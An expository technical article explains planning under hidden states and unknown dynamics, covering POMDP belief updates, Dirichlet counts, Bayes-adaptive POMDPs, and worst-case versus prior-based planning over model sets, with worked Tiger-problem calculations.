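# Planning with hidden states and uncertain dynamics: beliefs over models without an adversary

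## Hidden states and unknown dynamics

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of making repeated decisions when the true state of the world is hidden. For example, a doctor can see a patient's symptoms but not the illness, and must keep choosing between treating now and ordering another test. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) use this case to explain the model in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*. They also note that the usual solution methods need the exact probabilities with which illnesses develop and symptoms follow, though people rarely know these in practice.

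One response is to treat the probabilities as fixed quantities that, like the state, the agent cannot see. The designer specifies a prior, stating how likely each possible value is before any data arrive. The agent then keeps a single belief about both the state of the world and its dynamics, and plans with that belief. Worst-case planning instead guards against the least favourable probabilities in some set, and needs no prior. Explaining the approach based on a prior requires first describing the ordinary POMDP, in which every probability is known.

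### The POMDP and its belief

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build a POMDP from these parts:

- S, a finite set of states, and A, a finite set of actions
- Ω, a finite set of observations
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′
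- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for action a in state s
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1

T and O together are the dynamics, and a model is one complete setting of both. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, which discounts a reward of 1 after 15 steps to 0.86.

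Because the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that make o likely, and dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new belief add up to 1.

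Kaelbling and colleagues run the update in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that is equally likely to be on any of the three plain squares has the belief (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second such move, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Not seeing the goal is evidence about the agent's position, because an agent that had been on the second square would probably have reached the goal.

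Why is the belief enough to act on? The past can affect the future only through the present state, so whatever the history can contribute to a prediction, it contributes through the probabilities of the present states, and those are the belief. Two different histories that end in the same belief therefore give every future plan the same prospects and call for the same action. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It lets the planner treat the belief itself as the state of a new problem, one in which nothing is hidden, and the best expected return V satisfies

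V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that follows b after a and o. No separate rule for gathering information appears in this equation, and none is necessary. V is convex in b: it tends to be low in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and higher towards the corners, where it is nearly certain. An action that only sharpens the belief can pay for itself through the second term.

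The first term appears to reward the agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that the belief gives the true probabilities of the states because the update uses a correct model. This answer fails if T or O is wrong. The agent still computes a belief and maximises V, but neither describes its actual environment.

### The Tiger problem with a known sensor

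The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues work through in the same paper, is the standard small example. An agent stands before two closed doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a door chosen at random, and the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left returns to 0.5.

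At a belief of 0.5, opening a door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average, so listening is much better. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the belief in "left" becomes 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.15) = 0.85. A second "left" raises it to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97. Opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 after the first reading and about +6.7 after the second.

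How sure the agent should be before opening a door depends on how many decisions remain. With one decision left, it should open a door once its belief that the tiger is on the other side exceeds 0.90, where opening and listening both have an expected reward of −1. With two decisions left, the best plan always listens first, however sure the agent is, because opening a door would move the tiger and leave the agent with no information about its location for the last decision. Over an unlimited horizon with discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until one side leads by two readings and then open the other door. Only the lead matters, because a "left" reading and a "right" reading cancel exactly.

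### Chance and ignorance

The analysis so far assumed the agent knows that its sensor is 85% accurate. When Kaelbling and colleagues lower the accuracy to 65%, the lead the agent needs before opening a door rises from two to five. An agent that assumes 85% when the truth is 65% therefore opens a door far too early. At a lead of two, its belief is 0.97 when the readings justify only 0.78, and it computes a value of +6.7 for opening the door when the correct value is about −14.7. The opposite mistake is less serious: an agent that assumes 65% when the truth is 85% listens about seven times per door on average, when fewer than three would be enough.

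The agent now has two kinds of uncertainty about the sensor. The first is chance, which is part of the model: a single reading may be wrong even if the agent knows the sensor perfectly. The second is ignorance of the sensor's accuracy, which has a definite value that enough data could reveal. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, observe that probability distributions can capture both in the same way, and the whole approach depends on this.

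A planner can't simply replace an uncertain sensor with one of average accuracy. Suppose the sensor is equally likely to be 85% or 65% accurate. For a single reading, this is equivalent to a 75% sensor. But after two "left" readings, a sensor known to be 75% accurate gives a belief of 0.90 that the tiger is on the left, while the uncertain sensor gives 0.89, because a poor sensor makes both readings less reliable. The gap is small, but it falls right at the one-step threshold for opening a door. The two matching readings also raise the probability that this is the 85% sensor from 0.50 to 0.58, since a more accurate sensor gives matching readings more often. The agent has therefore learned about the sensor without ever seeing the tiger, which a planner that assumed a fixed accuracy of 75% could not do.

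Murphy distinguishes problems with hidden states and known parameters from problems with visible states and unknown parameters. The Tiger problem with an uncertain sensor has both hidden states and unknown parameters, and the combination is harder than either part suggests.

### Counting what the agent can see

The problem is easier if a lamp comes on after every reading and shows where the tiger is. The agent can then mark each reading correct or wrong and learn the accuracy p as it would learn the bias of a coin. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about p with two positive numbers, α for correct readings and β for wrong ones. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean is α ÷ (α + β).

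A correct reading has probability p, so the update multiplies the Beta density by p. This raises the exponent of p by one, which replaces α with α + 1. A wrong reading has probability 1 − p, so it replaces β with β + 1.

The size of the counts matters as well as their ratio. Counts of (17, 3) and (170, 30) both give an expected accuracy of 0.85, but one wrong reading lowers the first estimate to 17 ÷ 21, about 0.81, and the second only to 0.846. The initial counts need not come from real trials. Ross and colleagues point out that manufacturers often state how accurate a sensor is, and a designer can turn that figure into a prior. A poor prior does damage mainly at the beginning, when there are few data to correct it, but early performance matters a lot for an agent that has to act well while it learns.

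The Dirichlet distribution works the same way for any number of outcomes. It has one count per outcome, and the expected probability of an outcome is its count divided by the total. Each time the agent sees an outcome, that outcome's count goes up by one. In a decision problem with visible states, the agent keeps one set of counts for each pair of state and action, or |S|² × |A| counts for the transitions. Most authors also assume, for convenience, that these sets are independent of one another, so a robot that finds the floor slippery in one room learns nothing about the floor in the next.

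In a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see, the current state and current counts together form a larger state with known dynamics. The counts give the expected probability of each transition, and each transition changes the counts in exactly one way. The planning problem over these larger states is called the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) explain in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that its optimal policy is the best course of action for a Bayesian agent relative to its prior. On average, this policy cannot do better than one computed with the true dynamics.

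With the lamp off, the agent hears "left, left, right" but can't tell which readings to count as correct when it updates its counts of (17, 3). If the tiger is on the left, two readings were correct and one was wrong, so the counts should become (19, 4). If the tiger is on the right, they should become (18, 5). The agent needs to know where the tiger is to judge the sensor, but its only evidence about the tiger comes from the sensor.

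Ross and colleagues derive the Bayesian update for hidden states and unknown dynamics. The agent must consider every sequence of states that could have occurred, give each sequence its own counts, and weight it by how likely it is given the observations. The belief is then a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, instead of the single Dirichlet it would be if the state were visible. With |S| states, there are up to |S|^t sequences of earlier states after t steps. In the Tiger problem, the number of sequences doubles only when the agent opens a door, because the tiger does not move while the agent listens.

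In the formal tiger problem, the agent updates its belief from observations only, and after it opens a door it hears the tiger on either side with probability 0.5, regardless of where the tiger was. Counting the reward as an observation makes the learning problem easier, because each time the agent opens a door, the reward, such as the penalty of 100, leaves little doubt about where the tiger was.

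More data may not remove the difficulty. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) explain in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the agent's belief about the counts might never converge to the true probabilities, even though the true counts, which are hidden, do so as experience accumulates.

### Where the approach comes from

The idea of planning for what one will learn is older than the POMDP and comes from control engineering. Feldbaum published the first of four papers on it, *Dual control theory. I* (1960), in a Russian journal of automation. Dual control is named for the controller's two jobs, which are to steer an uncertain process towards its goal and to probe the process to learn about it (Corva 2026, *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*). According to Klenske and Hennig, Feldbaum already joined the physical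 state and the unknown parameters in one augmented state.

Klenske and Hennig also show how a controller that doesn't probe can fail to learn. In a system with x′ = ax + bu + noise, the agent chooses the push u to bring x to zero but is unsure of b, the strength of its push, which has mean μ and variance σ². The push that minimises the expected loss of the next step alone is u = −aμx ÷ (U + μ² + σ²), where U is the penalty on pushing. As σ² grows, this push shrinks towards zero. Because b affects the outcome only through bu, a tiny push reveals almost nothing about b, so σ² stays large and the controller keeps doing and learning almost nothing. Control theorists named this the turn-off phenomenon. Planning at least two steps ahead avoids it, because the plan then accounts for how the second push can use what the first reveals. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the best first push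 is never zero but slightly positive or negative.

Dynamic programming solves the dual control problem in principle, but it nearly always requires too much computation in practice. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, called the corresponding problem for MDPs intractable in the 1990s, and *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) still describes the exact version as feasible only for relatively small problems. Machine learning researchers reached the same structure through a different line of work. Bellman studied it in 1961 as adaptive control, and Duff (2002), in the dissertation *Optimal learning*, treated it as the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Research on hidden states developed separately. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, trace the POMDP to Åström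 in 1965 and to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the model from operations research in the 1990s, still assuming that its dynamics were known. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, combined the two lines of work by including the counts in the hidden state.

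## Deciding between a prior over models and a worst case

The construction of Ross and colleagues needs a prior to set the initial Dirichlet counts. A designer who can list the possible models but cannot say how likely each one is may prefer worst-case planning, which chooses the policy with the highest return under its least favourable model. On some problems, planning with a prior and worst-case planning lead to opposite actions.

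Suppose an agent acts once, and either model 1 or model 2 is true. Action A gives a reward of 10 under model 1 and −10 under model 2, while action B gives 2 under both. An agent with 90% of its prior on model 1 expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from A and 2 from B, so it chooses A. A worst-case planner compares the lowest rewards, −10 and 2, and chooses B. With probability p on model 1, A has an expected reward of 20p − 10, which is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6, so the two planners disagree only above that threshold. Further evidence for model 1 changes the worst-case choice only if it rules out model 2.

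The same rules apply to multi-step policies. Let Vᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π when model i is true, and wᵢ the prior probability of model i. Planning with a prior maximises Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(π), and worst-case planning maximises minᵢ Vᵢ(π).

Sets of models come in two main forms. A robust POMDP usually gives each probability a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for the accuracy of a sensor, and so contains infinitely many models. A multi-environment POMDP, studied in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025), has a finite list of complete models with the same states, actions and observations. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the name hidden-model POMDP for essentially the same problem.

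### Compromises between the average and the worst case

Worst-case planning can be too cautious. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent choosing between founding a company, which may make a fortune or go bankrupt, and teaching school for low pay at almost no risk. A worst-case planner would choose teaching. The paper's "soft-robust" objective instead averages the return over the set of models, using a fixed distribution. Putting more weight on pessimistic models makes the agent more cautious, while putting all the weight on one target model makes it aggressive and exposed to errors in that model.

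The formula is the same as expected return under a prior, but this agent does not use its experience to work out which model is true. Its policy depends only on the current state, and the distribution treats the probabilities at each state as independent of those at other states. Derman and colleagues can therefore replace the set of models with a single average model. This works if the environment draws new probabilities at every visit to a state but, as with the average Tiger sensor, it can fail when the probabilities stay fixed. For example, a machine might keep running from one hour to the next with probability 0.5 under one model and 0.9 under another. It would run for 2 hours on average under the first and 10 under the second, so the expected time is 6 hours if the models are equally likely. With the average probability of 0.7, it would run for only 3.3 hours on average.

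Another compromise keeps the prior but gives more weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the planner chooses α. With 90% on model 1, the CVaR of action A is 10 − 2/α for any α from 0.1 to 1. It equals 8, the ordinary average, when α is 1, and −10, the worst case, when α is 0.1. At α = 0.25 it is 2, so the planner is indifferent between A and B. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces each step's expected cost under the current belief with the CVaR of that cost.

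CVaR treats uncertainty about which model is true the same way as chance within a model. If a known model gave A a 10% chance of returning −10, a CVaR planner would rate A just as low. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) separates the two by taking the worst case over models and applying a risk measure to the distribution of returns within each model. Its framework covers expected value, CVaR, mean-variance and entropic risk, which is an exponential measure. With hidden states, the resulting problems are decidable for total reward over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one.

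### When nature picks the model

The worst case is usually treated as a game. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this game for problems with visible states. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses transition probabilities from the allowed set to minimize the agent's return. The opponent serves to define a guarantee, and using it does not require believing that the environment is hostile. The rules of the game still matter a great deal, especially whether nature must pick one model and keep it.

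Grand-Clément's example has a start state, a good state that pays 1 and a bad state that pays 0. The good and bad states both lead back to the start. Under one model, the first action always leads to the good state and the second always leads to the bad one. Under the other model, they are swapped. If the model stays fixed, the agent can choose its first action by tossing a coin, then repeat that action if it led to the good state and switch if it did not. From the second round on, it always reaches the good state. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that ignores its history.

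If nature can instead pick again at each visit, before the agent acts, the last round carries no information about the next. The agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, and the value is again 2.37.

A worst-case planner does not always try to learn, even when the model is fixed, because learning can lower its payoff under the least favourable model. In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose the agent chooses repeatedly and sees each payoff. An agent with 30% on model 1 tries A once if it has at least four rounds, because the chance of earning 10 in every later round outweighs the expected loss from the trial. The worst-case planner never tries A, however many rounds there are, because it considers only the result under model 2, where the trial leaves it 12 worse off than playing B throughout. It does learn in the coin-toss example, because learning there does not lower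 its payoff under either model.

Measuring regret, the shortfall from the best return possible under the true model, changes the result. Over ten rounds, always playing B has a regret of 80 under model 1, while trying A once and then adapting has a regret of at most 12. A planner that minimises its largest regret therefore strongly favours trying A once. Bovy and colleagues note that researchers in unsupervised environment design, who generate training environments for learning agents, use this criterion on the same kind of model set.

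The game becomes more delicate when states are hidden. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, introduce the term stickiness for the point at which nature's choices become fixed. They illustrate it with a delivery drone:

- Under full stickiness, nature picks once. The drone has a dented blade, which makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability.
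- Under zero stickiness, nature picks afresh at each step. Wind pushes the drone off course by amounts that keep changing.
- Under partial stickiness, nature can delay some choices before committing. A city tries out different places for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, then settles on one arrangement.

When the agent can see the state, the best value it can guarantee is often the same whether nature picks the probabilities once or can pick afresh. The two values are equal if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that nature chooses the probabilities for each state-action pair separately. The agent then needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent with hidden states generally does need memory, and the two values can differ. In a small example by Bovy and colleagues, the best guaranteed value is 66⅔ when nature picks once and 65½ when it can pick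 afresh, because nature then adapts its later choices to what it has observed.

The order of play can matter even more. In another of their examples, nature commits to a probability before it sees the agent's action, and the agent guarantees 150 by randomising evenly between two actions. If nature sees the action first, it can set the probability to 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, and the value falls to 30. Earlier algorithms for robust POMDPs rest on different, often unstated, assumptions about these rules, so their values are not directly comparable.

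If a system's dynamics are fixed but unknown, its designer needs the version in which nature picks the model once. Other versions can protect against situations that cannot occur. For example, if a car's exact mass is unknown, a rectangular set allows nature to make the car heavy when it brakes and light when it accelerates, although its real mass is the same in both cases. Galesloot and colleagues cite this kind of freedom as a reason why standard methods for robust POMDPs can be overly conservative, and they fix the model at the start instead.

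### The model as part of the state

With a finite list of models and a prior over them, the problem can be written as an ordinary POMDP, so existing theory applies. The designer pairs each state s with the number i of a model to form the state (s, i). An action changes s and produces observations according to model i's probabilities, while i stays the same. The prior over models becomes part of the initial belief. For n models, the POMDP has n × |S| states, and the usual belief update revises the probabilities of the model and the state together.

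The Tiger problem with a sensor that is either 85% or 65% accurate, each equally likely, becomes a POMDP with four states. The initial belief gives each of them 0.25. After two "left" readings, the probabilities are:

| Tiger | 85% sensor | 65% sensor |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.560 | 0.328 |
| right | 0.017 | 0.095 |

The top row adds up to 0.89 and the 85% column to 0.58, which are the same beliefs about the tiger and the sensor as before. According to *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023), even the standard Tiger problem has this structure, because the door that hides the tiger can be treated as the unknown model of a problem whose states are visible.

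Dropping the prior changes only how the initial belief is chosen. Bovy and colleagues (2025) proved that a multi-environment POMDP is equivalent to an adversarial-belief POMDP, which is an ordinary POMDP except that nature chooses the initial belief from a set. The state is still the pair (s, i), and the agent looks for the policy with the best return under the least favourable initial distribution over i.

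This puts both approaches on one graph. In the A and B example, the best expected payoff at belief p is the higher of two lines, 20p − 10 for A and 2 for B. An agent with a prior reads the graph at its own value of p. The worst-case value is the lowest point on the graph, which is 2 and occurs at every p from 0 to 0.6. For longer problems, each plan contributes one such line (or plane, if there are more models), and a linear program finds the lowest point of their upper edge. The worst-case value is therefore what a Bayesian agent would expect under the least favourable prior.

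A policy that is optimal under a prior may not achieve the best worst-case guarantee. At p = 0.6, A and B have the same expected payoff, so a Bayesian agent may choose either, but only B guarantees 2. The best guarantee may also require the agent to randomise, whereas an ordinary POMDP with a known prior always has an optimal deterministic policy. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, give an example with two possible starting states and a single decision. One action gives a payoff of 1 from the first state and 0 from the second, and another does the reverse, so a coin toss between them guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. Two further actions are not the best choice from either state, but a coin toss between those guarantees 0.75.

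### Computing a worst-case policy

An agent planning for the worst case may need to randomise, but Brice and colleagues proved that with n models it never has to mix more than n deterministic policies. Using this, they showed that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy guarantees a given return over a finite horizon. Problems in this class can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though they may take exponential time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the ordinary finite-horizon POMDP is in the same class. Theoretical complexity therefore gives no reason to prefer a prior to a worst case over finitely many models.

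The main obstacle in the proof is that writing down a complete policy, with an action for every possible sequence of observations, takes exponential memory. The algorithm therefore guesses each policy one action at a time. When it finishes a branch, it records the branch's expected payoff under each model and erases the actions.

That algorithm is far too slow to use, so Brice and colleagues also built a practical one. It works up from short horizons to longer ones and keeps a list of payoffs for each, with one number per model, discarding any entry that another beats or equals under every model. They compared it with the 2025 algorithm of Bovy and colleagues, allowing an hour per problem:

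- On a robot navigation problem with 48 states, two possible starts and a horizon of two steps, the new algorithm took 0.02 seconds and the older one 304.
- In RockSample, a robot on a grid decides which rocks to sample. The new algorithm solved a version with 574 states, 35 models and a horizon of five in about 13 minutes, while the older one ran out of time.
- The longest horizon it solved was seven steps, with 32 states and two models, in 154 seconds.

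The horizon affected the running time more than the number of states or models did. Seven steps is very short for most applications. The older algorithm can also approximate the value of discounted problems with no fixed end, but it slows down quickly as models are added. On a 3 × 3 RockSample grid, it took about twice as long as solving every model separately with two models, 18 times as long with three and 65 times as long with four.

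Galesloot and colleagues gave up exact optimality to handle much larger sets of models. Their method, robust finite-memory policy gradients (RFPG), represents a policy as a small machine with a few memory states and adjustable probabilities for what to do and what to remember. A formal verification tool finds the model in which the current policy does worst, gradient ascent improves the policy on that model for ten steps, and the cycle repeats. The verifier merges transitions that several models share, so it checks them only once. RFPG is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and the worst-case return can fall from one round to the next, so the method keeps the best policy found so far. However, the verifier does compute how that policy performs in its worst model.

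They tested RFPG on six problems with between 81 and about 131,000 models. For comparison, they drew ten models at random from each set and gave them to two existing methods, a POMDP solver and plain gradient ascent. They ran each of these methods in two ways, first solving the ten models separately and keeping the policy with the best worst case, then combining the models into a single POMDP with a uniform prior, the construction with n × |S| states described above. Every method had an hour, and they repeated the experiment with ten different draws.

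On the three largest sets of models, the best competing policy reached 64% to 81% of RFPG's worst-case value across the full set, with the widest gap on the set of 131,000 models. Results on the smaller sets were mixed. The solver with a uniform prior did 7% better than RFPG on a set of 140 models, and gradient ascent with a uniform prior did 10% better on a set of 1,600.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether a prior is a good idea, since it scored every policy by its worst case. A solver with a uniform prior optimizes for the average, and in one detailed comparison it did better than gradient ascent on average but worse in the worst case. The evaluation also included thousands of models that were not among the ten. The experiment does show that a worst-case guarantee over more than 100,000 models is achievable, and that planning for the average of a small sample is a poor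 substitute for that guarantee.

RFPG also shows that a policy optimized for the worst case can learn which model it is in. In a small grid world, an obstacle is in one of three places and a wind blows the agent south. A policy computed for any one location hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in at least one of the other locations. The RFPG policy has only two memory states, but it uses its observations to infer the obstacle's location, and its expected penalty corresponds to hitting the obstacle at most 2% of the time.

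### Which rule fits which problem

The strongest case for a prior is that it uses everything the designer knows. Besides a manufacturer's figures, a prior can draw on how often each model occurs among similar patients or machines. When no such source exists, the probabilities can be arbitrary. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is known only to be between 950 and 1,050 kg. They see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the values in that range without information about which are more likely. Brice and colleagues add that good average performance under an arbitrary prior can hide bad performance under one of the candidate models.

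A uniform prior does not solve this problem, because it depends on how the designer lists the models. In the example of A and B, equal weights make A worth 0, so the agent chooses B. If the designer splits model 1 into two nearly identical versions, equal weights put two thirds of the prior on them. A is then worth 3.3, and the agent switches to A even though the world has not changed.

Duplicating a model this way doesn't affect worst-case planning, but the choice of which models to include can be just as arbitrary. If we add a model 3 in which A yields −10 and B yields −11, these become the lowest payoffs for each action, so the worst-case planner switches from B to A, however implausible model 3 is. An agent with a prior can give model 3 a probability of 0.1% and barely change its estimates, whereas a worst-case planner can only include the model or leave it out.

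Data can help decide which models the worst case should cover. Grand-Clément describes sets that contain every transition probability within some distance of the observed frequency, with a smaller distance where there are more observations. If the set contains the true model with 95% confidence, then the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true return with the same confidence. That guarantee can make the agent much more cautious. Suppose a designer tests the Tiger sensor 20 times and it is right 17 times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% interval that reaches down to an accuracy of about 0.55. At that accuracy, the agent needs eleven more readings for one door than for the other before its belief about the tiger passes 0.90, compared with two more at 85%. With 170 correct readings out of 200, the interval starts at about 0.75 and a lead of two or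 three readings is enough. Badings and colleagues note that Hoeffding's bound is typically very conservative in practice.

A worst-case guarantee may be worth the added conservatism when safety requirements are strict. If a regulator demands that a drone stay out of a no-fly zone under every plausible drift, a good average over drifts is not enough, because the policy can still fail badly under one of them. Badings and colleagues likewise say that robust methods may be preferable for safety constraints, though they can be significantly more conservative than probabilistic ones. The guarantee covers only the models in the set, so it does not apply if the designer leaves out the true one.

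Bovy and colleagues motivate their work with an example, adapted from earlier work on endangered birds, in which several experts give different models of the same population. A designer who does not want to favour any expert can look for one policy that does acceptably under all the models. In their RockSample tests, the guaranteed return of such a policy was close to what the agent could have earned by knowing the model, and far above the return of a policy that assumed the wrong one. They warn that the experts have to put their rewards on a common scale, or the one who uses the largest numbers can shift the policy towards their own model. A prior has the same weakness, because larger numbers also have more influence on an average. If the experts have track records, though, the designer can use them to weight the models in a prior, but not in a worst case.

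Repeated use favours a prior when the unknown model varies from one use to the next. Suppose 100 robots each face the choice between A and B, each robot has its own motor, and 90% of motors behave like model 1. If all the robots choose A, the total payoff is about 800, give or take 60, and if all choose B, it is 200. The prior is a measured frequency, and gains on some robots offset losses on others. But if all the motors come from one batch and share a single unknown model, choosing A yields 1,000 with probability 0.9 and −1,000 with probability 0.1. The expected payoff is still 800, but having many robots no longer reduces the risk.

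## Adding the unknown dynamics to the belief and updating it exactly

If there are finitely many models, a designer can pair the state with the model's number and run the ordinary belief update on the pairs. But unknown probabilities can rarely be limited to a finite list of values. The accuracy of the Tiger sensor, for example, could be any number between 0 and 1, so there would be infinitely many models to number. Ross and colleagues instead pair the state with a set of Dirichlet counts, which describes a distribution over all the possible models and is updated by addition after each step. They call the resulting decision problem the Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

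### The augmented state

The counts are stored in two tables. φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times action a has led from state s to state s′, and ψ(s′, a, o) is the number of times the agent has observed o after action a led to s′. Both tables start from the designer's prior counts. An augmented state (s, φ, ψ) consists of the hidden state and both complete tables. The Tiger problem has two states, three actions and two observations, so each table has 12 entries. If the designer knew nothing about the dynamics, an augmented state would consist of the tiger's position and 24 counts.

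Unlike the model number of the previous section, which never changed, the counts grow with every step. They record what an observer who had seen every state would have learned so far about the true probabilities T and O, which stay fixed here too.

Katt and colleagues use a single table that counts each combination of state, action, next state and observation. This shortens the formulas but requires more counts. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 observations, the single table has 1,000 entries, while the two separate tables have 300 in total. In their experiments, however, they use separate tables.

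### How an augmented state changes

Suppose the augmented state is (s, φ, ψ) and the agent takes action a. The probability that the next state is s′ is the average of T(s, a, s′) over all possible models, weighted by the Dirichlet density that φ defines. That average is a ratio of counts, and the same holds for observations:

Tφ(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) ÷ Σₓ φ(s, a, x)

Oψ(s′, a, o) = ψ(s′, a, o) ÷ Σₓ ψ(s′, a, x)

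Each row of each table needs at least one positive count, or the ratio is undefined. Once s′ and o have occurred, the new tables follow with certainty. The entry φ(s, a, s′) goes up by one, the entry ψ(s′, a, o) goes up by one, and everything else stays the same. If φ′ and ψ′ are the tables with exactly those two additions, then

Pr(s′, φ′, ψ′, o | s, φ, ψ, a) = Tφ(s, a, s′) × Oψ(s′, a, o)

and any other pair of tables has probability 0. The formula comes from the chain rule of probability. It has four factors, for the next state, the observation and the two new tables, and the last two are always 0 or 1.

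The ratios are averages, and replacing an uncertain probability with its average gave wrong answers for the Tiger sensor and for the machine that might break down. Here, each average is used for only one step and the counts are updated before the next, so the averages multiply to the right answer over any number of steps. For example, if a sensor's accuracy p has counts (5, 3), the probability of two correct readings in a row is 5/8 × 6/9 = 0.417. Averaging p² over the Beta distribution with those counts also gives 0.417, while squaring the average accuracy gives 0.391.

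The actions, observations and discount factor carry over from the original problem, and the reward is still R(s, a) because it doesn't depend on the counts. The initial belief over the hidden state is still b₀(s), and every augmented state with positive initial probability has the same prior tables φ₀ and ψ₀.

The result is a POMDP with known dynamics, even though T and O are unknown, because the formula gives the probability of the next event from a prior and a record of past events, and the designer has both. These probabilities are correct on average over environments drawn from the prior, but the real frequencies in any single environment will differ from them.

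The 2007 version by Ross and colleagues keeps the transition and observation functions of the larger problem separate. Its observation function is deterministic because the change in ψ from the old augmented state to the new one identifies the observation. The 2011 version merges the two functions into the single formula above.

### The exact update

The belief b is now a list of augmented states with their probabilities. After action a and observation o, the agent computes the new belief b′ as follows:

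1. Start with an empty list for b′.
2. For each augmented state (s, φ, ψ) on the old list, and each possible next state s′, form the tables φ′ and ψ′ by adding one to φ(s, a, s′) and one to ψ(s′, a, o).
3. Add b(s, φ, ψ) × Tφ(s, a, s′) × Oψ(s′, a, o) to the entry for (s′, φ′, ψ′) in b′, creating that entry if it does not exist.
4. When the loop is finished, divide every entry by the total.

This is the ordinary POMDP update from the first section, with augmented states in place of states. The total in the last step is the probability of the observation o given the old belief and the action. Learning the dynamics requires no separate procedure, because the counts are part of the augmented state.

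If the prior count φ₀(s, a, s′) is 0, the third step gives the transition from s to s′ probability 0, so no augmented state on the list will ever include it and its count will stay at 0. A designer who thinks a transition is unlikely but possible has to give it a positive prior count, however small.

### The Tiger problem with an unknown sensor

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a Tiger problem in which the agent knows everything except the accuracy of its hearing. The prior over that accuracy is four counts, (5, 3, 3, 5). The first two are for hearing "left" and "right" when the tiger is on the left, and the last two are for hearing "left" and "right" when it is on the right. The expected accuracy is therefore 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, on either side, while the true accuracy is 85%. The following calculation works through the first two readings.

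The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 on each side and hears "left". If the tiger is on the left, that reading had probability 5/8, and the count for it becomes 6. If the tiger is on the right, the reading was an error with probability 3/8, and the count for that error becomes 4. The products are 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125 and 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875, and dividing by their sum gives:

| Tiger | Counts | Probability |
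|---|---|---|
| left | (6, 3, 3, 5) | 0.625 |
| right | (5, 3, 4, 5) | 0.375 |

So far, the belief about the tiger is the same as for a sensor known to be 62.5% accurate. The agent then hears "left" again. On the first row, the probability of that reading is now 6/9, because the sensor has one more correct reading on its record. On the second it is 4/9, because the sensor has one more error. The products are 0.625 × 0.667 = 0.417 and 0.375 × 0.444 = 0.167, which gives:

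| Tiger | Counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| left | (7, 3, 3, 5) | 0.714 |
| right | (5, 3, 5, 5) | 0.286 |

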